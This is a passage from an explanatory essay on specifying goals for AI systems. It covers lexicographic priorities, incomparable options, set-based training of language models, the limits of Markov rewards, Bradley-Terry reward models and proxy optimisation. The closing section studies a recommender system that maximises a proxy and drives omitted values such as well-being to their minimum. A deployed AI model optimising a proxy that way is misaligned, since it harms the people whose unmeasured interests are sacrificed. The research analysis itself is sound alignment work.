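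That is true but incomplete, because a shutdown signal can fail too. Suppose a system could reduce the chance of missing the signal from one in a billion to one in two billion by checking the connection all day. Under strict priority it must do so, and it never gets to its tasks. The second number matters only when the first numbers tie, and two estimated risks are almost never exactly equal.

An obvious repair is to treat small differences in risk as ties. Suppose a designer ignores differences below 0.01 percentage points when the system chooses among these plans:

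| Plan | Risk of disaster | Benefit |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0% | 0 |
| B | 0.008% | 1 |
| C | 0.016% | 2 |

The system prefers B to A because their risks count as tied and B has the higher benefit. It prefers C to B for the same reason. But it prefers A to C because the difference in risk between them is too big to ignore. These preferences form a cycle, which exposes the system to a money pump.

The designer can break the circle by measuring every risk against the safest available plan. The system then picks B when all three plans are available. If A is unavailable, B becomes the safest plan, C's risk counts as tied with B's, and the system picks C. Whether B ranks above C depends on whether A is available, so neither a single score per plan nor a lexicographic pair can describe the rule.

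Most people probably give avoiding most dangers a very large weight but not strict priority. For example, they risk a crash when they drive to buy coffee. Shakerinava and colleagues concede that objectives nobody would ever trade off may be uncommon in practice. Lexicographic utilities fit best where the system can control whether it complies, as with an instruction not to switch off a monitor.

### Options that are neither better, worse nor equal

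*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) objects to completeness, an axiom that lexicographic utilities still satisfy. In one of its examples, someone must either stay in a democracy at severe risk of poverty or move to a country with material security but no political freedoms. She may prefer neither option without thinking they are equally good.

Philosophers use the small-improvement test to tell such a gap from a tie. *AI Agents and Hard Choices* (Wang, 2025) applies it to a student of Jean-Paul Sartre's who had to choose between fighting the Nazis with the Free French and caring for his elderly mother. If the options were tied, a slightly bigger contribution to the war would settle the choice in favour of fighting. That improvement wouldn't settle it for the student, so the options aren't tied.

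No single score can reproduce this pattern. Since the student prefers neither option, both must have the same score. The improved version of fighting must score higher than the original, so it must also score higher than staying, but he doesn't prefer it to staying.

A minority of philosophers think that in such cases one option is better or the two are equal, and the student just doesn't know which is true. Wang disagrees, arguing that the choice would stay hard even if the student could predict every consequence exactly. This argument isn't decisive, because the student might know every consequence and still not know how much each should count. But an AI adviser should do much the same on either view. It shouldn't tell the student that the options are tied, or recommend one because it scored 7.01 and the other scored 7.00.

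One way to represent a gap is to use a range of weights and count an option as better only if it scores higher at every weight in the range. Suppose fighting scores 10 for the country and 0 for the mother, staying scores the reverse, and the weight on the country can be anything from 0.3 to 0.7, with the rest on the mother. Fighting gets 3 points at one end of the range and 7 at the other, while staying gets 7 and 3, so neither is better. If fighting improves to 11 for the country, it scores higher than before at every weight. But at a weight of 0.3 it still loses to staying, by 3.3 to 7, so the gap remains.

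The width of the range of weights matters a lot. A common method in engineering uses no weights and keeps every option that no other option beats on all objectives. Wang points out that this method doesn't distinguish a gap from a tie. It even fails to settle an easy choice between preventing the Holocaust and eating a piece of cake, because eating the cake is better on one objective. A narrower range of weights fixes this, but someone has to decide its limits.

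### Does acting close the gap?

A commenter on *Apples, Oranges, and AGI*, a forum post about incommensurable values, finds incommensurability implausible as a guide to action because every action makes some trade-off between the values. For example, a hospital that buys a scanner instead of hiring nurses has made a trade-off, even if it had no view on how the two compare.

This argument is strongest for repeated choices. Suppose a road agency spends £3 million to save one life at a junction, and turns down three barriers that would each save a life for £1 million. If it treats every comparison of money and lives as a gap, it has no reason to regret either decision, even though the same money could have saved three people. The agency needs a consistent price for saving a life, even if philosophical argument can't settle what that price should be.

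Gaps in a system's preferences can also lead it through a series of trades to something worse than it started with. If it has no preference between staying and either version of fighting, it may swap the improved version of fighting for staying, and then swap staying for the original version. A rule against accepting anything worse than an option it has already given up would prevent this, but the system would have to remember what it gave up.

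The argument is weaker for a choice that someone makes only once. The student may join the Free French without ranking fighting above staying, and a small improvement to staying might not have changed his mind. A record of his choices won't show whether he preferred the option he picked. Benavoli and colleagues add that people who must choose between incomparable options may choose differently each time, which makes a perfectly rational person look error-prone.

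Wang describes a sensible division of labour in allocating donated livers. Researchers simulated hundreds of policies and recorded total deaths, differences in access between regions and the distances that organs travelled. They could discard any policy that did worse than another on every measure, but they left the choice among the rest to the policy community. Once officials adopt a policy, it determines how patients are ranked for each new liver. So the commenter is right that something has to settle the choice among the remaining options before anyone acts, but it doesn't have to be the system's own score.

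### Two different answers

A sum of separate scores favours repeating the best name, even for the person who wants different boat names. If name A scores 10 and name B scores 9, suggesting A twice gives 20 and suggesting one of each gives 19.

As with the coin toss, one can redescribe the outcome, this time as the whole set of suggestions. A score can then rank A and B together above two copies of A. But 1,000 candidate names make about eight trillion possible sets of five, so the designer needs a formula to score them.

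The right formula depends on why the person wants variety, which is often to hedge against a wrong answer. Suppose a doctor wants two possible diagnoses, and A has a 60% chance of being right and B a 40% chance. A set with two copies of A includes the right diagnosis 60% of the time, while a set with A and B always includes it. Scoring a set by its best member therefore favours variety without a separate term for it. *SPIRAL* (2026), which trains language models on sets of answers, also uses no separate measure of diversity.

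Scoring a set by its best member doesn't help with the boat names, because the best name scores 10 whether the other suggestion is B or another A. If people want variety for its own sake, the formula needs a term for how different the names are.

### Training language models on sets

*Poly-EPO* (Orney, Hamid and colleagues, 2026) uses such a term to train models on mathematics problems. It scores a set of answers by multiplying their average reward by their diversity, which is the number of different reasoning strategies divided by the number of answers. A second language model sorts the answers by strategy. Each answer then gets credit according to the average score of the sets that contain it.

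In the boat example, with two suggestions per set, this formula gives 10 × ½ = 5 for two copies of A, 4.5 for two copies of B, and 9.5 for one of each. The credit for an answer therefore depends on how often the model suggests each one. If the model suggests A 90% of the time, sets containing a given A average about 5.5, and sets containing a given B average 9. If it suggests A 10% of the time, the averages are about 9 for A and 5 for B. Orney and colleagues require this kind of dependence and exclude any set score whose average reduces to a fixed score per answer.

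They trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, and measured how often at least one of several attempts at a problem was correct. On this measure, their method gained up to 20% over the alternatives. With 32 or more attempts, the model did worse than before training if it was trained the ordinary way or with a diversity bonus added to each answer's own reward.

This is good evidence that set scores help a model explore, but the formula is a strange description of what a user wants. It gives the same score to four correct answers that share one strategy (1 × ¼) and to one correct answer and three wrong ones, all using different strategies (¼ × 1), though a student who asked for four solutions would not be indifferent between the two sets.

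Sampling each answer separately also limits what training can achieve. With the two boat names, the best a model can do is suggest A about 53% of the time, and its two suggestions will still match in about half of all sets. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (Puri, Damani et al., 2026) avoids this by having the model write three answers in one response, so that each answer can depend on the ones before it. The model earns a point for each correct answer, plus a separate reward for distinct answers. Without that second reward, three copies of one correct answer would get full marks.

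They compared this model with one they had trained to give single answers and then sampled three times. In each cell below, the first figure is for single-answer training and the second is for training on sets.

| Task | Correct answers per set | Accuracy of one chosen answer | Length in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical diagnosis | 0.62 → 0.79 | 0.50 → 0.42 | 1,191 → 677 |
| Questions with missing information | 0.17 → 0.27 | 0.19 → 0.19 | 1,466 → 544 |
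| Coding | 0.98 → 1.35 | 0.29 → 0.49 | 512 → 235 |

Asking the single-answer model to list three diagnoses raised its figure only to 0.67, so the training matters. The fall in accuracy on diagnosis, from 0.50 to 0.42, is a real disadvantage for a doctor who reads only the first suggestion. The fall may come from the reward, which gives a correct answer the same point wherever it appears in the list.

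*Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) suggests that variety doesn't always reduce quality. Its method combines a quality reward with a learned measure of whether answers differ in meaning. On five benchmarks, the resulting model's answers were better and more novel than those of models trained on quality alone.

Measuring meaning is worthwhile because near-copies can easily satisfy a rule against duplicates. Puri and colleagues count two programs as different if their code is structured differently. In their example, the model wrote three programs to check whether two numbers have the same number of digits. The first and third both turn the numbers into text and compare the lengths, differing only in which intermediate step they store.

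## What can a reward for each step not express?

A score for a whole outcome can at least depend on everything that happened. In reinforcement learning, a system usually gets a reward after each step instead, and its score is the sum of those rewards. Designers usually discount later rewards by a factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1, so the total is

$$G = r_1 + \gamma r_2 + \gamma^2 r_3 + \dots$$

With $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward of 10 adds 10 to the total if it comes immediately, 9 if one step later, and about 3.5 if ten steps later.

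Adding up rewards over time is a separate additivity assumption, like the sum over moments that Chappell criticised for human lives. Discounting keeps this assumption, because it only changes how much each moment counts. If the reward is also Markov, the past can't affect what a step is worth unless the current state records it.

Engineers accept these restrictions because they make planning easier. The value of a state is the reward for the next step plus $\gamma$ times the value of the state that follows, a relationship called the Bellman equation. A program can therefore find the best plan by working backwards, one step at a time. In an environment with 100 states, 5 actions and 10 steps, working backwards takes 5,000 small calculations, while there are 9,765,625 possible sequences of actions.

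### A pair of shutters

Suppose a robot paints a left shutter and then a right shutter, each either red or blue. The owner only wants the shutters to match. The robot's state records only which shutter is in front of it, so a Markov reward consists of four numbers: $L_r$ and $L_b$ for painting the left shutter red or blue, and $R_r$ and $R_b$ for the right one.

| Left | Right | Total reward |
|---|---|---|
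| red | red | $L_r + \gamma R_r$ |
| blue | blue | $L_b + \gamma R_b$ |
| red | blue | $L_r + \gamma R_b$ |
| blue | red | $L_b + \gamma R_r$ |

As with the two weekends of hiking and opera, the two matching plans have the same combined total as the two mismatched ones, $L_r + L_b + \gamma(R_r + R_b)$, so the matching plans can't both score higher. Therefore no Markov reward can express the owner's preference, whatever the discount.

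The designer can still get matching shutters by giving a point for each red shutter. Without discounting, two red shutters score 2, a mismatched pair scores 1 and two blue shutters score 0. But if there is only enough red paint for one shutter, the robot will paint one red and one blue, although the owner would much rather have two blue ones.

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, show that this trick can produce a Markov reward that makes any single policy optimal, as long as the policy picks one definite action in each state. They still require a reward to rank all the policies correctly, because training in a complex environment rarely finds the best one. The policy that was best when the designer wrote the reward may also become impossible later, as with the shortage of red paint.

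### Which tasks have a Markov reward?

Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, consider three ways to define a task. A designer might divide policies into acceptable and unacceptable ones, rank some or all policies, or rank trajectories, which are fixed-length sequences of states and actions. Ranking trajectories can express, for example, a preference for reaching a goal safely within thirty steps or, failing that, reaching a nearer goal within twenty.

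They prove that for each kind of task, there are cases that no Markov reward can express. (Abel and Ho later restated the result for acceptable policies as holding in every finite environment, which is too strong. In an environment with only one state, a reward of 1 for acceptable actions and 0 for the rest always works.)

A blog post with the same title, by Abel, Precup and colleagues (2021), gives an example with a robot in the corner of a grid with an obstacle in the middle. The robot should circle the obstacle, either clockwise or anticlockwise. No Markov reward makes these two policies better than all the others, because whether a clockwise step is right depends on which way the robot was already going. Each circuit passes through every cell around the obstacle, so if both circuits earned the highest total, both directions would have to be equally good in every cell. A robot that moved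 back and forth between two cells would then earn the highest total too.

The paper's other main result is a fast algorithm that, for any finite environment and any of the three kinds of task, finds a suitable Markov reward or shows that none exists. A policy's total is a weighted sum of the rewards for each action in each state, where the weight is the discounted number of times the policy is expected to take that action there. The requirement that one policy beat another is therefore a linear inequality in the unknown rewards, and standard software can solve a large set of such inequalities. The algorithm must be free to choose any real numbers as rewards, because the problem becomes NP-hard if only a limited set of values is allowed.

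Abel and colleagues also tried the algorithm on random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, most of them with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, no Markov reward could express some of the sets, and these failures became more common as the acceptable policies became less alike. Inexpressible tasks are therefore more than mathematical oddities, but the experiment doesn't show how often they matter in practice, since few people would want a random set of policies.

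A task can have a suitable reward in each of two environments but no single reward that works in both. This is a further problem for a designer who doesn't know the environment.

### When preferences have a Markov reward

Richard Sutton proposed that we can think of all goals and purposes as maximising the expected sum of a reward. In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022) work out exactly which conditions preferences must meet for this to be true. They start with preferences over lotteries whose outcomes are finite sequences of observations and actions, called histories.

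If those preferences satisfy the von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms, each history has a utility. The designer can then set the reward for each step to the amount it adds to the utility of the history so far. For the shutters, painting the right one red would earn 1 if the left one is red and 0 if it is blue. Without discounting, these rewards add up to the utility of the whole history, apart from a constant, so adding up rewards doesn't by itself rule out any of these preferences. But a reward defined this way may depend on everything that has happened, which a Markov reward can't do.

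Bowling and colleagues prove that preferences have a Markov reward exactly when they satisfy the four axioms and a fifth condition, temporal $\gamma$-indifference. Let $t$ be a single step, and let $A$ and $B$ be two ways things might continue after it. The condition requires that

$$u(t \text{ then } A) - u(t \text{ then } B) = \gamma(t)\,[u(A) - u(B)],$$

where the discount $\gamma(t)$ lies between 0 and 1 and may depend on the step. In other words, a step can shrink the difference in value between two continuations, but it can't enlarge or reverse it.

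One can test the condition with gambles. Suppose there is no discounting and a coin toss decides between two histories, one of which has an extra step before it. To meet the condition, the agent must not care which history has the extra step, even if it strongly prefers one history to the other.

Ordinary preferences often break this condition. Suppose Maria values watching a detective film 4 points more than going for a walk. If a friend tells her who the murderer is, she values the walk 5 points more than the film. The condition would then require $-5 = \gamma(t) \times 4$, which no discount between 0 and 1 satisfies. The preferences about the shutters break it in the same way, because the better colour for the right shutter depends on the colour of the left one.

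A preference can also break the condition without reversing. If a drink is worth 2 points more to Maria than a magazine, but 5 points more after a bag of salted nuts, the discount would have to be 2.5, which is above the upper limit of 1. Bowling and colleagues show that without this limit, the condition is equivalent to requiring that the past never change how an agent ranks lotteries over what comes next.

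Maria's preferences are not irrational, and they can satisfy all four original axioms. The fifth condition is therefore better understood as a description of what Markov rewards can express than as a rule sensible people should follow.

The theorem also excludes one of Abel and colleagues' counterexamples, in which the designer cares what an agent would do in a state it never reaches. Bowling and colleagues treat two policies as equally good if they always lead to the same histories. The designer can still prefer a robot that would behave well in a fire to one that would behave badly, as long as a fire is possible, because the two policies then lead to different lotteries over histories.

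### Trade-offs, risk and keeping options open

The fifth condition can be difficult to check, so Skalse and Abate look at three common types of task directly.

Suppose a taxi company has one reward for speed and another for safety, and ranks policies by some rule that uses both totals. Skalse and Abate prove that a single Markov reward can reproduce the ranking only if the rule is equivalent to a weighted sum of the totals. They note that this is a version of Harsanyi's theorem, with objectives instead of people. Except in trivial cases, a single Markov reward therefore cannot express lexicographic priority, the minimum rule or goals such as "as fast as possible, provided that the safety total is at least 90". The minimum rule is trivial, for example, when the same objective always has the lowest total.

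Their second type of task involves risk. Many people would take a certain $900,000 over an even chance of $2 million, and a square-root utility can represent this caution. But that utility is difficult to apply one step at a time. Rewards of 9 and 16 add up to 25, whose square root is 5, but the square roots of the separate rewards add up to 7. Skalse and Abate prove that if the discount factor is at least 0.5, two Markov rewards that rank all conceivable histories the same way can differ only in the zero point and unit of their totals. A designer therefore can't find a second reward whose total is the square root of the first one's.

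Bowling and colleagues describe a case in which a cautious agent needs memory. The agent first gets 0 or 1 at random, and can then choose to add 0 or 1. If it always adds 1, its total averages 1.5 with a variance of 0.25. If it adds 1 only when it first got 0, its total is always 1. The second plan is better if the designer subtracts more than 2 points from the average for each unit of variance, but the agent can carry it out only if it remembers what it first got.

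Consistent with this diagnosis, Skalse and Abate's result doesn't hold when only one route leads to each state. The state then shows everything that has happened, so a Markov reward can express the square root of the total, or any other function of it. But the designer has to know the environment in detail to write such a reward, and it may be wrong in any other environment.

The third type, which Skalse and Abate call modal tasks, concerns what a system could do as well as what it does. Their example is the instruction "you should always be able to return to the start state". A designer who knows a robot's building can penalise every place from which the robot cannot return. But no single reward expresses the instruction in every building. If someone fits a door that locks behind the robot, the robot can earn a perfect score under the old reward and still trap itself.

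Skalse and Abate object that making such a list defeats the purpose of reinforcement learning, which is supposed to work in unknown environments. The objection is strong for a household robot but weaker for a warehouse robot whose owner has an accurate floor plan. Modal tasks are useful for safety either way. If a simulator underestimates the risk of accidents, a robot that learned to avoid places where an accident is close should do better in the real world than one that learned to avoid only the accidents themselves.

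### No notation does everything

If Markov rewards are too limited, the obvious solution is a more expressive notation. But the 17 notations that Subramani and colleagues compared don't form a single scale from weak to strong. They prove that each of these five can express a task that the other four can't:

- regularised reinforcement learning, which adds a term for the policy itself, such as a bonus for acting unpredictably
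- a non-linear function of the usual score
- reward machines, which give the reward a small memory
- linear temporal logic, which checks whether a history satisfies a formula built from terms such as "always", "eventually" and "until"
- the long-run average reward per step, which ignores how the history begins

Other notations can express much more than a reward for each step. For example, some can assign any number to each complete history. Subramani and colleagues suspect that none of the most expressive notations is practical to optimise in general. They recommend choosing a notation to suit the task.

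### Visiting the museum once

The designer can often keep a Markov reward by changing the state, as with the cleaning robot that kept a record of the rooms. Suppose a tourist has two free afternoons, and an AI guide chooses the museum or the park for each. She wants to visit the museum exactly once. If the state records only which afternoon it is, this is the shutter problem in reverse, and the same sums show that no reward works. Abel and colleagues' two-state counterexample has this form.

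One added bit of memory can record whether she has already seen the museum. The guide's reward is then 1 for a first museum visit, −1 for a repeat visit and 0 for the park. Without discounting, the totals are as follows.

| Plan | First afternoon | Second afternoon | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Museum, park | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Park, museum | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Museum, museum | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| Park, park | 0 | 0 | 0 |

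The reward is still Markov and the guide still adds up its rewards, so the impossibility depended on information missing from the state. The same is true of the robot that should circle the obstacle, if its state includes its direction of travel.

If she wants to see the museum at least once, a reward without memory gets closer. If each visit earns a point, two visits score 2, one scores 1 and none scores 0, so all three acceptable plans beat the unacceptable one. But the guide will take her twice, because two visits score highest. Abel and colleagues show that in a case like this, no Markov reward can make the three acceptable policies equally good without making the fourth equally good too. With the extra bit of memory, the designer can give no points for a repeat visit.

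The guide may also need the bit. If the museum is sometimes closed without warning, a guide with no memory can't tell on the second afternoon whether she has already been inside.

Recording one bit of history at most doubles the number of states, but the number grows quickly as more history is recorded. Recording which of 20 sights she has seen, and in what order she first saw them, multiplies it by about 6.6 quintillion. A program that learns the value of each state separately would never learn them all. For this reason, Abel and colleagues doubt that rewards based on unrestricted histories are a reasonable target for learning, and Bowling and colleagues note that a limited agent may not be able to compute such rewards.

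The designer can make the state much smaller by leaving out whatever the tourist doesn't care about. If the tourist wants at most three museum visits in a year, the state needs a count from 0 to 3 but not the dates of the visits.

### Reward machines

Rodrigo Toro Icarte and colleagues proposed reward machines as a systematic way to add memory of this kind. A reward machine has a finite number of internal states, rules for moving between them, and a reward rule for each move. Suppose the tourist wants to see the museum and then have coffee. The machine starts in the state "museum next" and stays there, giving no reward, if she has coffee first. When she enters the museum, it moves to "café next". When she then reaches the café, it moves to "done" and gives a reward of 1 point.

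If the guide's state includes the machine's internal state as well as the tourist's location, the reward is Markov again, and ordinary learning methods can use it. The designer doesn't need to list every route through the city, so the same three-state machine could work in another city if something can recognise a museum and a café there.

But a finite machine has limited memory, so it couldn't check whether she had visited the museum exactly as often as the park during a trip of unlimited length. The difference between the two counts could exceed any fixed number of internal states.

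### Several rewards with minimum totals

A designer who doesn't want to add memory can use several Markov rewards and require the total of each to reach a minimum. Miura (2023), in *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward*, proves that this can separate any set of acceptable policies from the unacceptable ones, as long as every policy picks one action in each state and the designer treats policies that lead to the same behaviour alike. The designer never needs more rewards than there are unacceptable policies.

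Two rewards are enough for the shutters. One subtracts a point for red on the left and a point for blue on the right. The other subtracts a point for blue on the left and a point for red on the right.

| Left, right | Total of one reward | Total of the other |
|---|---|---|
| red, red | −1 | −1 |
| blue, blue | −1 | −1 |
| red, blue | −2 | 0 |
| blue, red | 0 | −2 |

If both totals must be at least −1, only the matching pairs pass.

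Minimum totals work less well when policies can randomise. In the museum example, the designer could count visits and require the expected number to be at least 1 and at most 1. A guide that tosses a coin each afternoon makes one visit on average, so it meets both limits, but half the time it takes the tourist to the museum twice or not at all. Miura shows that minimum totals fail whenever an unacceptable policy takes each action in each state as often, on average, as some mixture of acceptable policies. Minimum totals also only sort policies into passes and failures, so the designer needs something else to rank the policies that pass.

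### Formulas other than the sum

Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Recursive Reward Aggregation*, keep the state and the rewards as they are and change the formula that combines them. A program can calculate the discounted sum one reward at a time, by adding each reward to the discounted total of those after it. It can calculate the maximum in the same way:

$$\max(r_1, r_2, r_3, \dots) = \max\big(r_1, \max(r_2, r_3, \dots)\big).$$

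Some formulas need more than one running number. The range is found by subtracting the lowest reward from the highest, so it needs both. The average needs the number of rewards and their sum. Tang and colleagues derive a version of the Bellman equation for such formulas and adapt standard learning algorithms to use it. One of their tests was choosing investments, where they could aim for a high return relative to how much it varied.

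This solves the shutter problem. The designer can give 1 for each red shutter and 0 for each blue one, and tell the robot to minimise the range. The range is 0 for both matching pairs and 1 for both mismatched pairs. For the tourist who wants to see the museum at least once, the designer can give 1 for each visit and take the maximum, which is 1 for one or two visits and 0 for none.

Chance makes such formulas harder to use. Suppose only an agent's best single reward counts, and it already has a 7. It can now take a certain 6, or an even chance of 10 or 0. The gamble is better, because the agent ends with 10 half the time and keeps its 7 otherwise, for an average of 8.5. But if the agent considers only the rewards still to come, the certain 6 beats the gamble's average of 5, so it has to remember the 7 to choose correctly. Tang and colleagues note that an early method for maximising the best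 reward wrongly swapped the average and the maximum, and that some later methods added extra variables to the state.

### Rewards as a language

Abel and Ho compare rewards to sentences. Two reward functions with very different numbers can express the same preferences, and a seemingly harmless addition to a reward function can change the preferences it expresses.

One of their examples is a runner who wants to finish the Boston marathon in under four hours and rewards herself whenever she beats the previous day's time. Suppose she gets a point for each minute of improvement on a short training run. Times of 30, 28, 30 and 28 minutes earn her 4 points, while 30, 28, 28 and 28 earn her only 2, so she earns more by slowing down every other day. If she also loses a point for each minute added to her time, both sequences earn 2, and she gains nothing from the slow days. Andrew Ng and colleagues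 showed in 1999 that extra rewards must take the form of such gains and losses to leave the best behaviour unchanged in general.

As with languages, what a notation can express is separate from how easy it is to use. Abel and Ho list long-run averages, risk-sensitive goals and constraints as more expressive than Markov rewards, but still compatible with planning methods that work one step at a time. They can still be harder to use. Long-run averages, for example, are harder to compute than discounted totals.

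Abel and Ho leave open whether a theory of goals should start from rewards or from preferences. Reinforcement learning has mostly started from rewards, which are easy to compute with, but preferences seem a better starting point for writing a specification. A designer who starts from the tourist's wish can see that the guide has to remember one fact. If she starts by assigning points to places on a map, she may not notice the problem until the tourist is back at the museum.

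## Can a system learn such preferences from human judgements?

A designer who knows that a tourist wants exactly one museum visit can write a reward for that. Chatbot developers usually can't write down what makes an answer good, so they show people pairs of answers and train a reward model on their choices. The training can fail because the model's formula can't represent what people want. Even with a very flexible formula, it can fail because the collected choices may fit a wrong preference as well as the right one.

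### The Bradley-Terry model

Developers typically train reward models with a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. As *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) explains, it assumes that each answer $y$ to a request has a hidden score $r(y)$, and that a person chooses $y$ over $y'$ with probability

$$P(y \succ y') = \sigma\big(r(y) - r(y')\big) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(y) - r(y'))}}.$$

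Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a lead of 1 point gives 73%, and a lead of 5 points gives 99%. Training adjusts the scores to make the choices people made as probable as possible.

The formula doesn't restrict how $r$ depends on the answer. With a large enough neural network, $r$ can approximate any continuous function of its input, so a reward model can represent peaks and interactions within an answer. For example, it can give its highest score to answers of medium length, or reward a joke in a birthday message and penalise it in a letter of condolence.

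What it can't represent is a cycle. For any three answers,

$$[r(A) - r(B)] + [r(B) - r(C)] + [r(C) - r(A)] = 0,$$

so the three differences can't all be positive. If people usually choose A over B and B over C, the model must predict that they usually choose A over C.

If people choose A over B 73% of the time and B over C 73% of the time, the formula puts A 2 points above C and predicts that they will choose A over C 88% of the time. If they do so only 60% of the time, no scores fit all three figures, even though the preferences don't form a cycle.

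### Models that allow cycles

*From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) notes that cycles can arise when different attributes dominate different comparisons, as with the car buyer who compared one pair of cars on speed, another on safety and a third on beauty.

Zhang and colleagues' General Preference Model (2025) allows for such cases. It replaces the difference between two scores with a single score $s(y, y')$ for the pair, which only has to change sign when the answers are swapped, so that $s(y, y') = -s(y', y)$. For example, each answer can be placed on a circle, with $s$ as the sine of the angle from one answer to the other. Three evenly spaced answers are then 120° apart, and each beats the next with probability $\sigma(0.87)$, or about 70%.

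A cycle has no best answer, so developers who use such a model need a new goal for training. Nash learning from human feedback, proposed by Rémi Munos and colleagues, treats training as a game in which two players each try to give answers that people prefer to the other's. The goal is a strategy that no other strategy beats more than half the time. For the three answers on the circle, that means giving each one a third of the time.

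This is sensible if people's preferences really are cyclic, but a cycle in the data may have another cause. Suppose one rater ranks three answers A, B, C, another ranks them B, C, A, and a third ranks them C, A, B. Each rater is consistent, yet two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. This is Condorcet's voting paradox. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) uses it to explain cycles in language models' preferences, describing those preferences as a mixture of several consistent orderings. It suggests that training gives a model the perspectives of many people instead of those of one coherent agent.

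If a pool of human raters produces a preference cycle that no individual rater has, a cyclic reward model fits the pooled data but misrepresents each rater's preferences. The developer should model the raters separately instead. She can check whether the cycle comes from pooling by asking the same person about all three pairs.

### Half a peak looks like a slope

Suppose the true value of an amount $x$ is $-(x - 5)^2$, and raters have only compared amounts between 0 and 5. More is always better in that range, so the function $r(x) = x$ ranks every compared pair correctly. But it ranks 10 above every smaller amount, although 10 is as bad as 0.

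| Amount | True value | Rising line | Levels off at 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −25 | 0 | −25 |
| 3 | −4 | 3 | −4 |
| 5 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| 7 | −4 | 7 | 0 |
| 10 | −25 | 10 | 0 |

A careful developer would reject the rising line after checking how often the raters agree. If their choices follow the Bradley-Terry formula, they choose 1 over 0 almost every time, because 1 scores 9 points higher, but they choose 5 over 4 only 73% of the time. The rising line predicts the same percentage for both pairs.

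The last column of the table is harder to reject because it also fits every percentage. Satiation and a peak can't be distinguished using only amounts below the peak, and this column still rates 10 as perfect. A developer could get the right answer by assuming that the curve is quadratic. Each extra unit adds 9, 7, 5, 3 and then 1 point, so the next would add −1. But the peak would then come from her assumption rather than from the raters' judgements.

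The same thing happens with interactions. Suppose nobody has ever served the tea drinker milk and lemon together. An additive score then fits the other three cups perfectly, with 1 point for any cup, 2 more for milk and 1 more for lemon. But it gives a cup with both 4 points, the highest score, even though lemon curdles the milk.

### Choosing the right comparisons

Only a pair in which the rater prefers the smaller amount can contradict the rising line. In this example, the two amounts in such a pair must average more than 5, as 4 and 7 do. Including some amounts above 5 isn't enough, because a rater who sees 3 and 6 will prefer 6, which is closer to 5, and the rising line predicts the same choice.

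If the developer is confident that there is only one peak, she can find it quickly, for example when it could be anywhere from 0 to 10.

1. Raters prefer 4 to 7, so the peak is below 7.
2. They prefer 4 to 2, so it is above 2.
3. They prefer 5 to 4, so it is above 4.
4. They prefer 5 to 6, so it is below 6.

Real raters are inconsistent, so each step needs several answers, and more when the amounts are closer together. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, it takes about 19 answers to be reasonably sure that raters prefer 5 to 6, and about 260 to be as sure that they prefer 5 to 5.5. An error of half a unit does little harm here.

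Developers usually collect comparisons between answers that their current model writes, which makes the problem worse. If those answers are all short, raters may consistently prefer the longer one. Training then pushes the model towards answers longer than any the raters saw, where the reward model can only extrapolate. One remedy is to collect new comparisons from the trained model's answers and repeat the process. Another is to look for pairs that plausible scores rank differently. The rising line and the true curve rank every pair between 0 and 5 the same way but rank 5 and 10 differently, so a few comparisons of 5 with 10 are more informative than thousands between smaller amounts.

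Testing whether two features interact requires comparisons that change only one feature at a time. For example, the developer asks people whether lemon improves plain tea, and then whether it improves tea with milk. If the answers differ, lemon and milk interact.

When they don't differ, we can still detect an interaction from the percentages. The Bradley-Terry formula turns each percentage into a difference in scores. If the tea drinker's choices follow it, he picks lemon over plain 73% of the time, a difference of 1 point, but picks milk and lemon over milk alone only 5% of the time, a difference of −3 points. The interaction is −3 − 1 = −4, the same number as before. This calculation assumes that his mistakes follow the formula, an assumption the gamble test for the farmer's field doesn't need.

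### When the score omits a feature

Comparisons cannot reveal the effect of a feature that nobody thought to vary. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) examines what happens when a system maximises a score that leaves something out.

In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, a person cares about several attributes of the world, and more of each is always better. The system's score, called a proxy, covers only some of these attributes and always rises with each one it covers. All the attributes draw on the same limited resources, and each has a lowest possible level. They prove that if the system settles on a final state, every attribute the proxy omits will be at its lowest level. If one were higher, the system could lower it and spend the freed resources on an attribute the proxy includes.

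Their example is a recommender system for online content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. The true value is the sum of these four quantities, whose squares can add up to at most 100. The proxy includes only revenue and engagement quality.

Suppose all four start at 4 and none can fall below zero.

| Stage | Revenue | Engagement | Diversity | Well-being | True value |
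|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 16 |
| Spare resources used up | 5.8 | 5.8 | 4 | 4 | 19.7 |
| Proxy maximised | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 |

The proxy works well at first, so people might trust it. The best possible state has all four at 5, for a total of 20, and the system gets close to it before it starts sacrificing diversity and well-being.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove that the loss can be arbitrarily large if some omitted attribute can fall far enough. The result requires a technical condition called compactness, which roughly means that pushing any attribute further must eventually become either impossible or not worth what must be given up in the others.

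Neth, in *Against Proxy Optimization*, objects that this condition excludes any true value with a lowest possible level, although proxies can obviously fail even if there is a limit to how bad things can get. He also points out that if the lowest level is high enough, the person can still end up better off. In his example, someone cares equally about happiness and beauty, and the system maximises happiness alone. The final total value is about 4.25, which is worse than starting with 3 of each but better than starting with 2 of each.

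Neth suggests a simpler condition. If a feature omitted from the proxy starts above its minimum, and every possible state with that feature at its minimum is worse than the starting point, then maximising the proxy eventually leaves the person worse off than doing nothing. This is an improvement because people can often judge whether the condition holds. For example, a university department that counts publications can ask whether it would rather keep its present research or have any number of papers with no significance.

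The assumption that a cut to any attribute frees resources for every other deserves more suspicion than either of them gives it. Being polite takes a chatbot almost no resources, so it could stay polite even when optimized for a score that omits politeness.

### What changes if values peak

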